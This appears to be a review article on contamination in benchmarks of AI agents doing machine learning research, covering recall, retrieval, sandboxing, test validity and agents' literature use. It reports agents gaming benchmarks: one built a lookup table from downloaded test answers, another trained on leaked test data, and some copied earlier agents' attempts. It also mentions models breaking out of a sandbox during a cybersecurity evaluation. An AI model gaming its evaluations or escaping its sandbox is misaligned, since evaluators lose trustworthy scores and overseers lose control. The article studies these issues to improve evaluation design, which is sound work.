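# Literature use and prior knowledge in contamination-proof machine learning research tasks

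## What contamination is and what the protections against it remove

A machine learning research task tests an AI system by giving it a small research project and scoring the result. The system is usually an agent, which is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a shell, an editor and sometimes a search engine. It gets a goal, some starter code and limited computing time, and it tries to beat the starter code's result. AI companies and outside researchers use such tasks to judge how much of AI research AI could do by itself.

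An agent's ability to do machine learning research is hard to test because the field is unusually public. Language models train on its open papers and code, and an agent with a browser can look up much of what its model has not memorized. Test designers therefore add protections to their tasks, but many of these also stop agents from doing things that human researchers do every day, such as reading papers or building on somebody else's code.

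### The parts of a task

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines a task as a triple (R, T, g), where R is a starter repository, T is a task description, and g is a grader that scores the state of the agent's files. A task can also have a time and money budget. One task concerns tokenization (splitting text into units for a language model) in materials science. The repository contains the data loaders and existing methods, the description sets the goal of better scores on 12 sub-tasks, and the agent has 12 hours and $10 for model calls.

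This task is based on a 2025 conference paper. The task's designers took the paper's public code, deleted the method that the paper introduced, and kept the rest. The agent's result is its score divided by the paper's score, so 1.0 means that the agent matched the human researchers. Because the task is based on a published paper, a complete solution is public, and anyone can search for it by the paper's title.

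Other benchmarks follow the same plan with different limits. *FML-bench* (2026) has 18 tasks in which a validation run takes at most 40 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) and a full agent run has 100 steps. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) has 48 tasks, all from papers with public code. In both, the agent starts from a working baseline, so it receives some earlier work however tightly the designers restrict everything else.

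### Recall and retrieval

Contamination is any route by which a test's answer reaches the system being tested, so that its score no longer reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts these routes first by whether the information arrives during training or during the test.

Recall is the use of knowledge that training stored in the model's weights. In a crude example from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of a well-known dataset about Titanic passengers after it was shown the first few rows.

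Retrieval is the use of knowledge that the agent finds during the test by searching or reading. *DoGBench* (2026) is a benchmark for writing software documentation, with tasks taken from real changes to public projects whose identities are masked. In an audit of an earlier version, 31% of runs had found the original change anyway. Another 6% had copied from other agents' earlier attempts on the same machine, so retrieval can happen without the web.

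Neither route is contamination by itself. Angulo and colleagues state that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without the ability that the test is meant to measure. For example, an agent that recalls a standard optimizer and uses it to train a network is doing what any competent researcher would do, but an agent that recalls the exact method the designers deleted from the starter code already has the answer.

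A source is answer-bearing if an agent can reach the target result by copying it, with no further choice, adaptation or testing. Background knowledge covers earlier results and techniques that help but that the agent still has to choose, adapt and test. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, since an agent may need to change only two lines from a paper on a neighbouring problem. Angulo and colleagues face the same difficulty with tasks that are new but follow a familiar pattern. They set no threshold for these tasks, and instead ask evaluators to alter the task in ways that should not matter and report how much the score changes.

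A closed-book task is one without internet access or supplied literature. An open-book task lets the agent read papers, documentation or code. The term "closed-book" is slightly misleading because the agent can still use what is stored in its weights, which for a large language model includes much of the published field.

### Five protections

The common protections work on different routes and cost different things.

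| Protection | What it closes | What it leaves open | Ordinary research it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written task | Recall and retrieval of a ready answer, if the problem itself is new | Everything known about similar problems | Discovering that someone has already solved the problem |
| Task from a paper published after the training cutoff | Recall of that paper | Retrieval of that paper; recall of older work | None directly |
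| Private task | Recall and retrieval of the test item | Recall and retrieval of the public sources behind it | None for the agent, but outsiders cannot check the test |
| Offline sandbox | Retrieval from the web | Recall; answers left inside the sandbox | Reading papers and documentation, copying public code, downloading pretrained models |
| Filtered search | Retrieval of the blocked sources | Recall; copies that the filter misses | Reading whatever the filter blocks, harmless work included |

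Newly written tasks vary a lot in how new they are. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark, rewrites real code changes and security flaws as requests from a fictional colleague, so searching for the wording of a request turns up nothing. However, the benchmark's description acknowledges that the model may still have trained on the original code. Writing a problem that nobody has solved takes much more work but protects much better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also requires that solutions to similar problems do not score well when copied naively, so it can allow internet access. A model then can't do well just by remembering or finding such a solution, though knowing the field presumably still helps.

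A model's training data includes nothing published after its training cutoff. A task from a paper published after that date is safe from recall, as long as no earlier version of the paper was public before it. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of biomedical tasks, dates every paper by its earliest appearance anywhere and excludes 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. It rejects the easier option of telling a model to ignore what it knows, citing evidence that models use that knowledge anyway.

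A late publication date protects a task only from models with earlier training cutoffs, so each new model requires a new check. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose 2025 papers for *ResearchGym* because these probably postdated the cutoffs of the leading models of the time. *BioStudyBench* lists cutoffs for eight models, the earliest of which is September 2025. Claude Opus 5.5's is June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra's is the end of April 2026. The *ResearchGym* papers have therefore lost this protection for current models. Protection can be lost even faster. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, draws its "post-cutoff" portion from papers of May to August 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1's cutoff already falls within that period.

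Choosing a paper published after the model's training cutoff doesn't prevent retrieval, because the agent can still find the paper on the web. Designers who rely on late papers therefore usually need a second protection. If they ban network access, the agent misses months of recent literature, because its training ends at the cutoff and it can't look up later work.

Keeping the tasks private takes nothing away from the agent. But Angulo and colleagues find that a held-out test prevents only one of the five kinds of contamination they distinguish, leakage of the test items themselves. Their example is a private genomics test written from published case reports, which are in the training data even though the questions are secret. Privacy also means that outsiders have to trust the designers about what the tasks contain.

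An offline sandbox is the bluntest of the five protections. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) disables networking because access would turn problems with published solutions into retrieval exercises, and it installs every package in advance. *DoGBench* also blocks network access, for the reason its 31% figure shows. Both benchmarks give up some realism on purpose, and *DoGBench* acknowledges that internet access can be valuable in ordinary documentation work.

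How much realism is lost depends on the details, since "offline" combines several bans that could be imposed separately. In *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, the agent reaches the network through an allow-list, a list of the only addresses it may contact without asking. It can install packages from the standard repositories and fetch reference data and method tools, and the instructions encourage it to do so "rather than guessing". The agent can therefore reuse existing software but can't browse freely.

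A sandbox cannot stop a model from recalling what it learned in training. It may also contain the answer itself, since a repository's version history can include the very change that the agent has to make. Angulo and colleagues count this as contamination during the test even though nothing crosses the network. They also describe an incident in July 2026 in which models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their sandbox. Safety settings had been deliberately relaxed for those runs, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that a network ban does not guarantee isolation.

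Filtered search is meant to let a model read related work without finding the answer. Designers can set a date limit or use a blocklist, a list of web addresses that the search tool refuses to return or open. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system for proposing research ideas, retrieval covers only papers from before January 1, 2026, and the target papers are all later. The filter doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the designers also asked five models about ten of the target papers each and found no reliable recall. This is weak evidence, because a model that cannot describe a paper on request may still have learned its main idea. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), which attributes part of the strong performance of search agents to leaked answers, recommends the stricter approach of having every agent search the same isolated collection, so that only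 the model or its reasoning differs.

### What the 2024 benchmarks allowed

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for much of this work, and neither was strictly closed-book under its published rules. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI built *MLE-bench* from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. They forbade agents to look at other people's solutions online but did not forbid internet access itself, and they asked developers to report whether their agent had it. A second rule, aimed at recall, required the agent to train a model to make the predictions instead of writing them into the submission file from its own knowledge.

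Chan and colleagues also tested whether recall was inflating the scores. They rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide where each came from, and GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts, against 8.5% with the original text. This is reassuring about GPT-4o, but the test covered only that one model from 2024 and used the same datasets in both conditions. They offered no guarantee about later models.

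The other benchmark, RE-Bench, relied more on newly written tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues class its tasks as hand-crafted and give it a middling rating for freedom from contamination. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) list it in *1GC-7RC* as having seven tasks of up to 8 hours, with no requirement to train models from scratch. They mainly wanted to add that requirement.

### A worked example: 1GC-7RC

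The name stands for "Single Graphic Card: Seven Research Challenges". Kampa and colleagues published the seven tasks in May 2026, including modelling Shakespeare's text character by character, classifying small images, predicting which molecules inhibit HIV and forecasting transformer temperatures. The agent gets a baseline training script that it may change, a locked script that prepares the data and computes the score, one A100 GPU, and 40 to 120 minutes.

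The rules forbid internet access, the installation of packages and, on six of the seven tasks, pretrained weights (the parameters of a network that someone has already trained). Image segmentation is the exception. There the agent may use two pretrained networks, because training a competitive model from scratch would not fit in the 80 minutes. A human researcher who sat down to the same seven problems would normally do several things that these rules exclude:

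- Look up what has already worked on the dataset. The molecule task has a public leaderboard whose top entry scores 0.848, where the baseline has 0.706 and the best agent averaged 0.778. (The top entry is an enormous ensemble, so the comparison is not a fair one, but a researcher would at least want to see it.)
- Download a published implementation of a strong method and adapt it.
- Fine-tune a pretrained network. For classifying images or news articles this is often the first thing to try.
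- Install a specialist library. The baseline for molecules is in plain PyTorch, without the PyG library for graph networks, and the agent cannot add it.
- Fetch more training data.
- Paste an error message into a search engine. Three runs failed because a compilation step had renamed the stored parameters and the locked script could not load them, which is the sort of problem that a search might well have solved.

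The seal is weaker than it sounds, because Kampa and colleagues enforce it by putting the rules in the prompt, auditing the logs afterwards and disqualifying runs that broke them. Angulo and colleagues would not count the prompt as a control, since it works only if the system under test complies, but they do count a review of the transcripts.

Agents can still use what they recall from training. All seven datasets have been public for years, and published results exist for most of the tasks. Kampa and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the benchmark as a test of "implicit" machine learning knowledge, meaning knowledge the model acquired in training. The agents clearly had plenty of it. Three of the seven wrote a modern transformer design for the Shakespeare task without any sources to consult, and the best agent overall, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, improved on the baselines by 30% on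 average.

Kampa and colleagues also note that agents often did better on tasks close to common training data, such as text classification, than on rarer ones, such as graph learning. They think this fits the hypothesis that agents rely more on memorized patterns than on reasoning from first principles. That may be right, but some of the tasks could also be harder to improve within an hour, and the study did not include a comparison with unfamiliar datasets that would distinguish the two explanations. An agent gets the same score whether it remembers a good published configuration for TinyImageNet, the small-image dataset, or works out an equally good one itself.

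## The case for and against testing research ability without prior knowledge

An agent's score on a research task reflects both what the agent already knew and what it worked out during the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) makes an influential argument that a test of intelligence has to separate the two. But psychologists who study testing worry that a test can exclude so much that it no longer measures the ability it is named for.

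### Skill that knowledge can buy

Chollet, then at Google, was mostly criticizing the use of board games and video games to measure progress in AI, but his argument applies to any test of skill. If developers know a task in advance, they can improve a system's skill at it by building in knowledge of the task (called a prior) or by training the system on more examples. Neither method necessarily makes the system better at tasks it hasn't seen.

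A program could play a video game by storing situations in a table with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would play the move listed for the most similar one. With enough entries it could play any video game well, but its method for handling new situations would be as crude as when the table was nearly empty. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

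A strong human chess player must have been good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program can play just as well without learning anything. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into new skills over some range of tasks. A test of intelligence in this sense has to control for priors, experience, and how far the tasks differ from what the system has already met.

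In 1943, the psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced a similar distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, and crystallized intelligence, the ability to use what one has learned. Chollet links skill to crystallized intelligence and the acquisition of skill to fluid intelligence. In 1949, Cattell published a test meant to require no cultural knowledge, a goal that later scholars judged very hard to achieve. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a comparable attempt, with puzzles that assume only an explicit set of priors close to those humans are born with.

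By this standard, a closed-book machine learning task is a poor test of fluid ability, because nobody knows how much relevant material each model learned in training. Following Chollet strictly would require problems on which no published technique helps, and it is hard to see how those would still be machine learning research. Banning reading also removes a good opportunity to watch an agent learn. An agent that reads an unfamiliar paper and gets its method to work on different data has acquired a skill from very little experience, which is close to what Chollet wants to measure.

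Some critics question the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark like ARC may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

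Chollet concedes, though, that performance on a task is the right measure when doing that task is the end goal, and for research tasks this concession matters more than either criticism. People who give agents machine learning projects often want to know how much research AI could do, and in that case knowing the field is part of the job. The concession doesn't extend to memorized answers, because the goal is progress on open problems, and reproducing last year's paper from memory shows very little about whether an agent can make it.

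### Too narrow or too easy

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. The ability a test is meant to measure is called its construct. A test can go wrong by leaving out important parts of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation, or by letting something outside the construct affect the scores, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. The irrelevant factor sometimes makes a test too hard, as when long-winded questions lower a poor reader's science mark, and sometimes too easy, as when a few pupils already know the passage in a reading test.

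A leaked answer makes a test too easy in this way. Removing the literature risks underrepresentation, since finding, judging and adapting earlier work is part of research. It can also make a task hard for irrelevant reasons. In 1GC-7RC, for instance, three runs failed because of renamed parameters, and few people would count remembering the fix as research ability.

Messick holds that both faults are present to some degree in every assessment, so a designer who has dealt with one still has to look for the other. A closed-book task on a famous dataset can easily have both, since the agent may remember a good published configuration but can't read anything newer.

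Messick calls deciding what is irrelevant to a test "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American teaching standards made it part of a broader ability called mathematical power. Similarly, literature search interferes with a test of whether a model can devise an optimizer from first principles, but belongs in a test of whether an agent could do a research engineer's job. Designers who say only that they are testing "research" don't tell readers which of these they mean.

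### Open-book and closed-book exams

Education researchers disagree about whether students score higher in open-book exams, where they may consult books or the internet, than in closed-book exams, where they may not. *STEM exam performance* (Mizori, Sadiq and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight studies and found open-book marks 5.91 points higher on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 2.79 to 9.04). The eight results varied far more than chance would explain, and the pooled analysis could not rule out cheating or differences in supervision as the cause. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies and found that students tended to do better in closed-book exams, particularly when they had prepared more for them.

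The exam studies may understate how much access helps an AI agent. Students who expect to have the book may study less and so lose some of the benefit of having it, but a model's weights are the same whether or not it can use the search tool.

Access to sources may help people understand and apply knowledge nearly as much as it helps them recall facts. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared second-year medical students who sat a closed-book exam in 2019 with the next year's students, who had the internet. The average score rose from 73.0% to 88.7% on factual questions, and from 70.4% to 84.4% on questions that required understanding or application. However, the two groups answered mostly different questions, and nobody supervised the second group. The exam also had no questions that called for analysis or evaluation,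 which are the ones most like research.

Allowing internet access can make a test more realistic without making it a better measurement. In *An exploratory study into the effect of time-restricted internet access*, Dijksterhuis, Jozwiak and colleagues (2013) gave 153 trainee gynaecologists a 150-question test and then 30 minutes online to change their answers. Trainees changed an average of 8.4 answers, 6.7 of them to the correct one. They thought the test with internet access better reflected the knowledge their work required. But internet access did not improve the test's reliability or how well its scores distinguished experienced trainees from inexperienced ones.

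When comparing agents, their ranking matters more than their average score. *Open-book Tests to Complement Assessment-programmes* (Heijne-Penninga, Kuks and Schönrock-Adema) analysed 14 medical exams that each had an open-book and a closed-book section. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between scores on the two sections was 0.96 in one group of students and 0.94 in the other, so the two formats ranked students almost identically.

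*Comparison of open and closed book test for admission in medical school* (Cade, Riou and colleagues, 2018) found much less agreement. Only half of the students in the top fifth on closed-book exams were also in the top fifth on an open-book one. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the open-book exam had 15 questions on a single elective and the closed-book marks covered 12 other subjects.

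The most suggestive result for AI comes from *The Effect of Open- vs. Closed-Book Testing on Performance*, in which practising paediatricians and medical students took a graduate-level exam with and without books. The doctors' average was about the same in both conditions, and their two sets of scores correlated highly. The students did better with books, and their two sets of scores correlated only weakly. Perhaps books make little difference to people who already know a field, while everyone else's open-book scores also depend on a separate skill, the ability to find information. It is very uncertain whether models behave similarly, but if they do, search should change the ranking of agents most on work published after their training cutoffs.

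The effect of allowing access to texts also depends on the questions. Walland (2025), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments*, studied an exam that sets the same essay questions whether or not students have a clean copy of the play. Most of the 17 comparisons, each for one question in one country, showed small differences that were not statistically significant. By the same logic, a search tool changes what a research task measures only if the task rewards searching. AQA, a British exam board, notes in its summary *Open-book exams* that an open-book exam may need to be longer or have fewer questions, which can make the results less reliable. Similarly, an agent with a fixed budget has less time for experiments if it spends some of it reading.

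### A hypothetical pair of agents

In this hypothetical example, two agents attempt the same ten research tasks, first without outside sources and then with a search tool. Each task is scored out of 100.

| Agent | Closed-book average | Open-book average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 30 |

Agent A leads by 10 points without sources, and agent B leads by 15 points with them. The first column compares what the agents can do with only the knowledge in their weights, and the second adds access to the published literature. A laboratory that wants help with its next project should probably choose B, because the agent will have internet access there. Someone who wants to know how well a model would perform when there is nothing to look up should give more weight to the first column, although A may lead there because it memorized more.

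The gains are harder to interpret. A's small gain may reflect poor searching or prior knowledge of most of what it found, while B may have gained a lot because it reads well or because it found the answers. Suppose the logs show that B copied a complete solution on four of the ten tasks and scored 100 on each. Its average on the other six must then be 50, since 4 × 100 + 6 × 50 = 700. If A averaged 55 on those six without copying anything, B's open-book lead came entirely from the copied solutions. An evaluator can use the open-book scores only if they can identify which sources gave away the answer.

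### Where background knowledge ends

An agent given background knowledge still has to choose, adapt or test something, unlike an agent given a source that contains the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn's rule for TasteVal is that naive copies of solutions to similar problems must not score well, which suggests a way to tell the two kinds of source apart. The designer can submit a source's solution unchanged and see what it scores.

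Suppose the target paper applies a technique to satellite images, and an earlier paper applied the same technique to medical images. If the earlier paper's code reaches the target result unchanged, that paper is answer-bearing, even though it used a different dataset. More often, the agent would have to pick the technique out of dozens, retune it and test whether it helps. The earlier paper is then background knowledge, and noticing that the technique might transfer is arguably the research itself. For cases in between, where the unchanged code gets most of the way to the target result, a designer could report that code's score as a floor and give the agent credit only for improving on it.

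A paper that reports a failure usually contains nothing to copy, so it counts as background knowledge, but it can still help the agent a great deal. If a task has five plausible approaches and a paper shows that four of them fail, the agent has little left to test. And if the task is to find out whether a certain method works, a paper showing that it fails gives the agent the answer.

The size of the change a public repository needs is a bad guide to whether the repository is answer-bearing. A repository that needs only a different file path is clearly answer-bearing, even though an unmodified copy would crash and score nothing. The starter code in *ResearchGym* is also a published project with one thing missing, but there the missing thing is the whole research problem. "Adaptation" in the definition therefore has to mean a change that requires a research decision, and somebody has to judge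 which changes require one.

Real runs produce awkward cases too. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested a research agent built at Meta on the 20 tasks of a benchmark called AIRS-Bench. The agent beat the best published result on 11 of them. The team then audited the code and found that six of these successes were clean and five were not. They ranked the shortcuts from most to least severe:

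- On a set of questions about finance, the agent downloaded the original project's repository, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78.
- On a language-understanding task, it trained on public "validation" data that was in fact the benchmark's test set.
- On a programming task, it used an existing code model that had probably seen the benchmark during its own training.
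- On two tasks about how pairs of sentences relate, it used models that other people had already trained for a very similar purpose.

The first two plainly gave the agent the answer, although in the second it still had to train a model. Nobody can settle the third without knowing what was in the code model's training data. The fourth looks like ordinary good practice, since a researcher who wanted the best score would first look for a suitable pretrained model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues object that such a result reflects the choice of model more than any new method, and their objection is fair if the benchmark is supposed to measure invention.

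The clean successes also depended on published work. On four tasks on predicting molecular properties, the agent improved on the published results by 8% to 29% using known network designs and standard techniques, such as averaging several models. These techniques were background knowledge, because the agent had to choose, combine and test them.

### Private benchmarks or fair game

The agent built by Hambardzumyan and colleagues reached an average leaderboard percentile of 83.1 after 72 hours on 30 of the *MLE-bench* competitions. They note that many of the best human solutions to such competitions are public, so the underlying model may have seen them in training. The agent improved with more computing time, but more time also allows more attempts, each of which could reproduce a remembered solution. If the chance were 2% per attempt, for example, 50 independent attempts would produce at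 least one with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The improvement could therefore come from recall as well as from reasoning, and they conclude that evaluators need private benchmarks to measure research ability separately.

(The same team reports that "overfitting" in earlier agents came from noisy evaluation and not from memorizing data. That finding concerns the validation data an agent sees during a run, and it is no evidence about what the model remembers from training.)

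Even a private benchmark would not separate recall from research altogether, since the agent could still apply remembered techniques to the secret task.

The opposite position is that all public knowledge could count as "fair game". The agent would read the winning solutions and the blog posts about them, look for gaps, and try to do better. Copying earns nothing if the score counts only improvement on the current public record, as in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. This fits Chollet's concession well, since a better result is the actual goal. The drawback is that the record improves over time. An agent tested in December has to beat a harder record than one tested in June, so their scores are not directly comparable.

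The finance task also shows that allowing "all" public knowledge is too permissive. The lookup table beat the best published result by 0.22, and it would have counted as a success under a rule that rewarded only improvement on that result. A task can allow papers, code and blog posts, but the test answers have to stay hidden.

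## How much researchers and AI agents draw on earlier work

The main argument for letting agents read earlier work is that human researchers do it all the time. Surveys and citation data support this, but they can't show how much worse research would be without the literature. The evidence on AI agents is newer and more mixed. Agents may write better papers on well-studied topics, but they find only a fraction of the papers that experts cite.

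### Time spent reading

*Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (Tenopir, Christian and Kaufman, 2019) analysed 606 responses to a 2018 international survey. Researchers reported reading almost 20 articles a month on average, up from 12 or 13 when this series of surveys began in 1977. According to a Scientific American article about the series, an article counts as read only if the person got past the title and abstract to the main text.

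Information Today's *How researchers discover, read and use scholarly literature* puts the time a researcher spent on the literature in 2018 at 234 hours. That is about four and a half hours a week, or nearly an hour per article.

A larger survey in 2019, of more than 3,000 researchers, produced similar numbers. Research Information's *Avoiding extra sifts and longer shifts* reports that they spent an average of over five hours a week reading articles and just over four hours searching for them. An offline task removes both activities unless it supplies a folder of papers, in which case it removes only the search.

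These figures are rough, because people had to estimate their own reading and few of those invited replied. Tenopir and colleagues warn that their respondents may not be representative, and only 63 of them were computer scientists. The totals cover only articles, not time spent reading other people's code. Hours of reading also don't measure how much the reading helped, since a researcher could read 20 articles in a month and use one.

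### Papers as combinations of earlier work

Citation data cover far more research and don't depend on anyone's memory. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) examined 17.9 million papers to see what earlier work each one combined.

They took every pair of references in a paper's bibliography and noted which two journals the references came from. They then counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in that year's papers, and compared this with the counts after a computer had shuffled the citations at random:

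z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

The z-score is positive when the pair is more common than expected by chance and negative when it is rarer. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper has many such scores, one for every pair of references. Uzzi and colleagues used the median score to measure how conventional a paper was overall. They used the 10th percentile to examine its rarer combinations, and counted the paper as having unusual combinations if that score was below zero. Fewer than 4% of papers had a median below zero, so almost all of them mainly combined sources that researchers often cite together.

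A paper counts as a hit if it is in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. The table shows the percentage of hits in each group.

| Overall conventionality | With unusual combinations | Without unusual combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of papers | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Lower half of papers | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful group drew mainly on familiar combinations and added a few rare ones. If prior knowledge explains this pattern, a researcher needs to know the standard work in a field and something from outside it.

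However, the pattern is less general than Uzzi and colleagues thought. Their shuffle could replace a reference with one from any field. Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Co-citations in context*, found that one such shuffle raised the number of genetics references in a set of applied physics papers from 1 to 1,496. Ordinary combinations within physics look very conventional compared with that baseline.

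When Bradley and colleagues shuffled citations only within a field, the results differed by field. Conventional papers were more likely to be highly cited in immunology and metabolism, but in applied physics novelty was associated with high citation counts. They also cite an earlier follow-up by Boyack and Klavans, which found that only 64.4% of 243 fields had their highest hit rate among papers that were both conventional and novel.

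Even a universal pattern would not show that knowing earlier work makes research better. A paper in a crowded area has more potential readers and so more potential citations. Researchers also choose how to present their work. Uzzi and colleagues give the example of Newton, who presented the laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although the newly developed calculus had been important to his insights. A conventional bibliography might likewise reflect reviewers' expectations more than the work the researcher used. Above all, there is no comparison group, because nearly everyone who publishes has access to at least some of the literature.

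Surveys and bibliographies don't measure code reuse, which is a large part of how machine learning researchers build on each other's work. Papers such as those behind DeltaML-Bench have public code, but that doesn't show how often people reuse it. The evidence that human research depends on earlier work is therefore weakest for code reuse, the kind of reuse that matters most to machine learning tasks.

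### AI-written papers in crowded and sparse areas

An agent that learned from the literature might do better on topics with more of it. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) looked for this effect in economics papers from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, in which agents write complete empirical papers using public data. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, judges the papers in pairs, and the results give each paper an Elo rating, as in chess. The sample contained 981 papers by agents and 41 human-written papers from leading journals.

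Zampa measured each paper's "literature support", meaning how crowded its area of economics is. The first step was to convert its abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Zampa did the same for about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000, then found the 100 abstracts most similar to the paper's own and calculated:

S = (1/100) × Σ exp((s − 1)/τ)

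Here s is a neighbouring abstract's similarity to the paper, with 1 for identical embeddings, and τ controls how quickly a neighbour's contribution shrinks as s falls. A high score requires many close neighbours, because at the main setting, τ = 0.1, a neighbour with similarity 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum and one with similarity 0.7 adds only 0.05.

Among the agents' papers, those with one standard deviation more literature support scored an estimated 45 Elo points higher (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 83.1). Under the standard Elo formula, a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. This difference is small compared with the average gap of 480 points between the human papers and the agents' papers. For human papers, the estimated difference was 10.8 points (interval −34.3 to 56.0).

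The judge may simply prefer familiar topics. Zampa argues that such a preference should also have helped human papers in crowded areas, so it cannot be the whole explanation. But with only 41 human papers, the interval for people includes the agents' 45 points. A direct test of the difference between the two groups was inconclusive for Elo but statistically significant for a second, more cautious rating. Zampa calls the interpretation suggestive, which seems right.

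Another possible explanation is that well-studied topics have better public data, which would help an agent even if it knew nothing about earlier papers. The pool of abstracts also included the project's own papers, so an agent's paper could gain support by resembling other agents' papers.

Even if the literature itself is what helps, the study can't show whether the agents remembered how economists usually study a topic or looked it up. A ban on searching would hurt them only if they looked it up.

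### Finding the relevant papers

Access to the literature helps an agent only if it can find the relevant papers. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven deep-research agents, products that search the web over many steps and write a report. Each agent received the topics of 72 highly cited surveys about language models and had to collect the papers that such a survey should cover. The experts' lists averaged 53 papers.

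The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the experts' papers, and the worst found about 3%. Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer agents, which listed many more papers but at best found slightly more of the experts' papers than o3 did.

| Agent | Experts' papers found | Papers listed per survey | Listed papers that experts cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.9% | 35.4 | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20.9% | 66.2 | 18.7% |
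| GPT-5.6-sol | 23.8% | 94.4 | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 25.1% | 171.0 | 8.0% |

Qwen3.8-Max listed almost five times as many papers as o3 but found only about two more from each expert list. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer agents were given a neutral description of each topic instead of the survey's title and were told not to copy existing surveys. The original prompts also varied. Three of the weaker agents could list only papers on the preprint site arXiv, and because of a template error, Gemini's prompts described every survey as being about aligning language models.

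The survey itself contains the answer, since its bibliography is the list that the agent has to produce. In the original test, agents found the survey in 119 of 504 runs. Zhang and colleagues point out that finding it could not directly raise the score, because a survey is not on its own list. Agents could still have copied its bibliography, but there is little sign that they gained much this way. Qwen's older agent accounted for 77 of the 119 runs and found only about 4% of the experts' papers.

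Missing four-fifths of the experts' papers is probably less serious than it sounds. Another expert would have cited a somewhat different set, and Zhang and colleagues did not have people attempt the same search. A survey also aims for coverage, whereas someone improving an optimizer may need only two or three papers.

Agents are much better at finding one particular paper than at finding background reading for a project. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 1,200 new literature-search questions across four broad fields. For half of the questions, the agent had to identify a single paper from clues such as its number of authors, a result in one of its figures, and references it shares with another paper. For the other half, it had to find background reading for a project. GPT-5 had the best average on both, with 71.7% for single papers and 26.3% for background reading.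 The background-reading score gives double weight to the two most relevant papers.

More searches did not make up for poor search quality. On the single-paper questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran nearly twice as many searches as GPT-5 and scored 38.0%. These agents all date from 2025. Newer ones may do better, though the TaxoBench re-test suggests modest improvement on broad searches.

Hu and colleagues also found that an agent's performance depends heavily on its search tool. They replaced the web search in DR Tulu, an open-source agent, with search over a fixed collection of up to about 50,000 papers per field. With BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, the agent's score on single-paper questions rose from 42.0% to 81.2%. With ReasonIR, a retriever built on a language model and trained for harder queries, the score reached only 49.3%. The agent tended to write its queries as strings of keywords,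 which suited BM25 better.

Some of the rise came from having fewer papers to search, in a collection certain to contain the right one. But the gap between the two tools matters when designing an open-book task, because an agent may make poor use of the literature due to its search tool. Agents may also not use a good tool, as those in ResearchGym mostly did not use literature search.

### Discovering answers or confirming them

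An agent that searches may still rely mainly on what it learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how agents answer questions from *BrowseComp*, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Without tools, six models on average answered 26.1% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, reached 44.5%.

The researchers then removed every document that supported the correct answer from a fixed collection and gave the same models a tool to search the rest. The models' average fell to 6.2%, much lower than without search.

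In more than half of the search queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in earlier search results. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The researchers conclude that agents often guess from memory and then search mainly to confirm the guess, which they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. The results fit that account, but some of the behaviour is easier to defend than the agents' low use of good evidence. The remaining documents included misleading ones, and an agent that drops a guess after finding no support for it is arguably being careful. Knowledgeable people also start a search from their own hypothesis.

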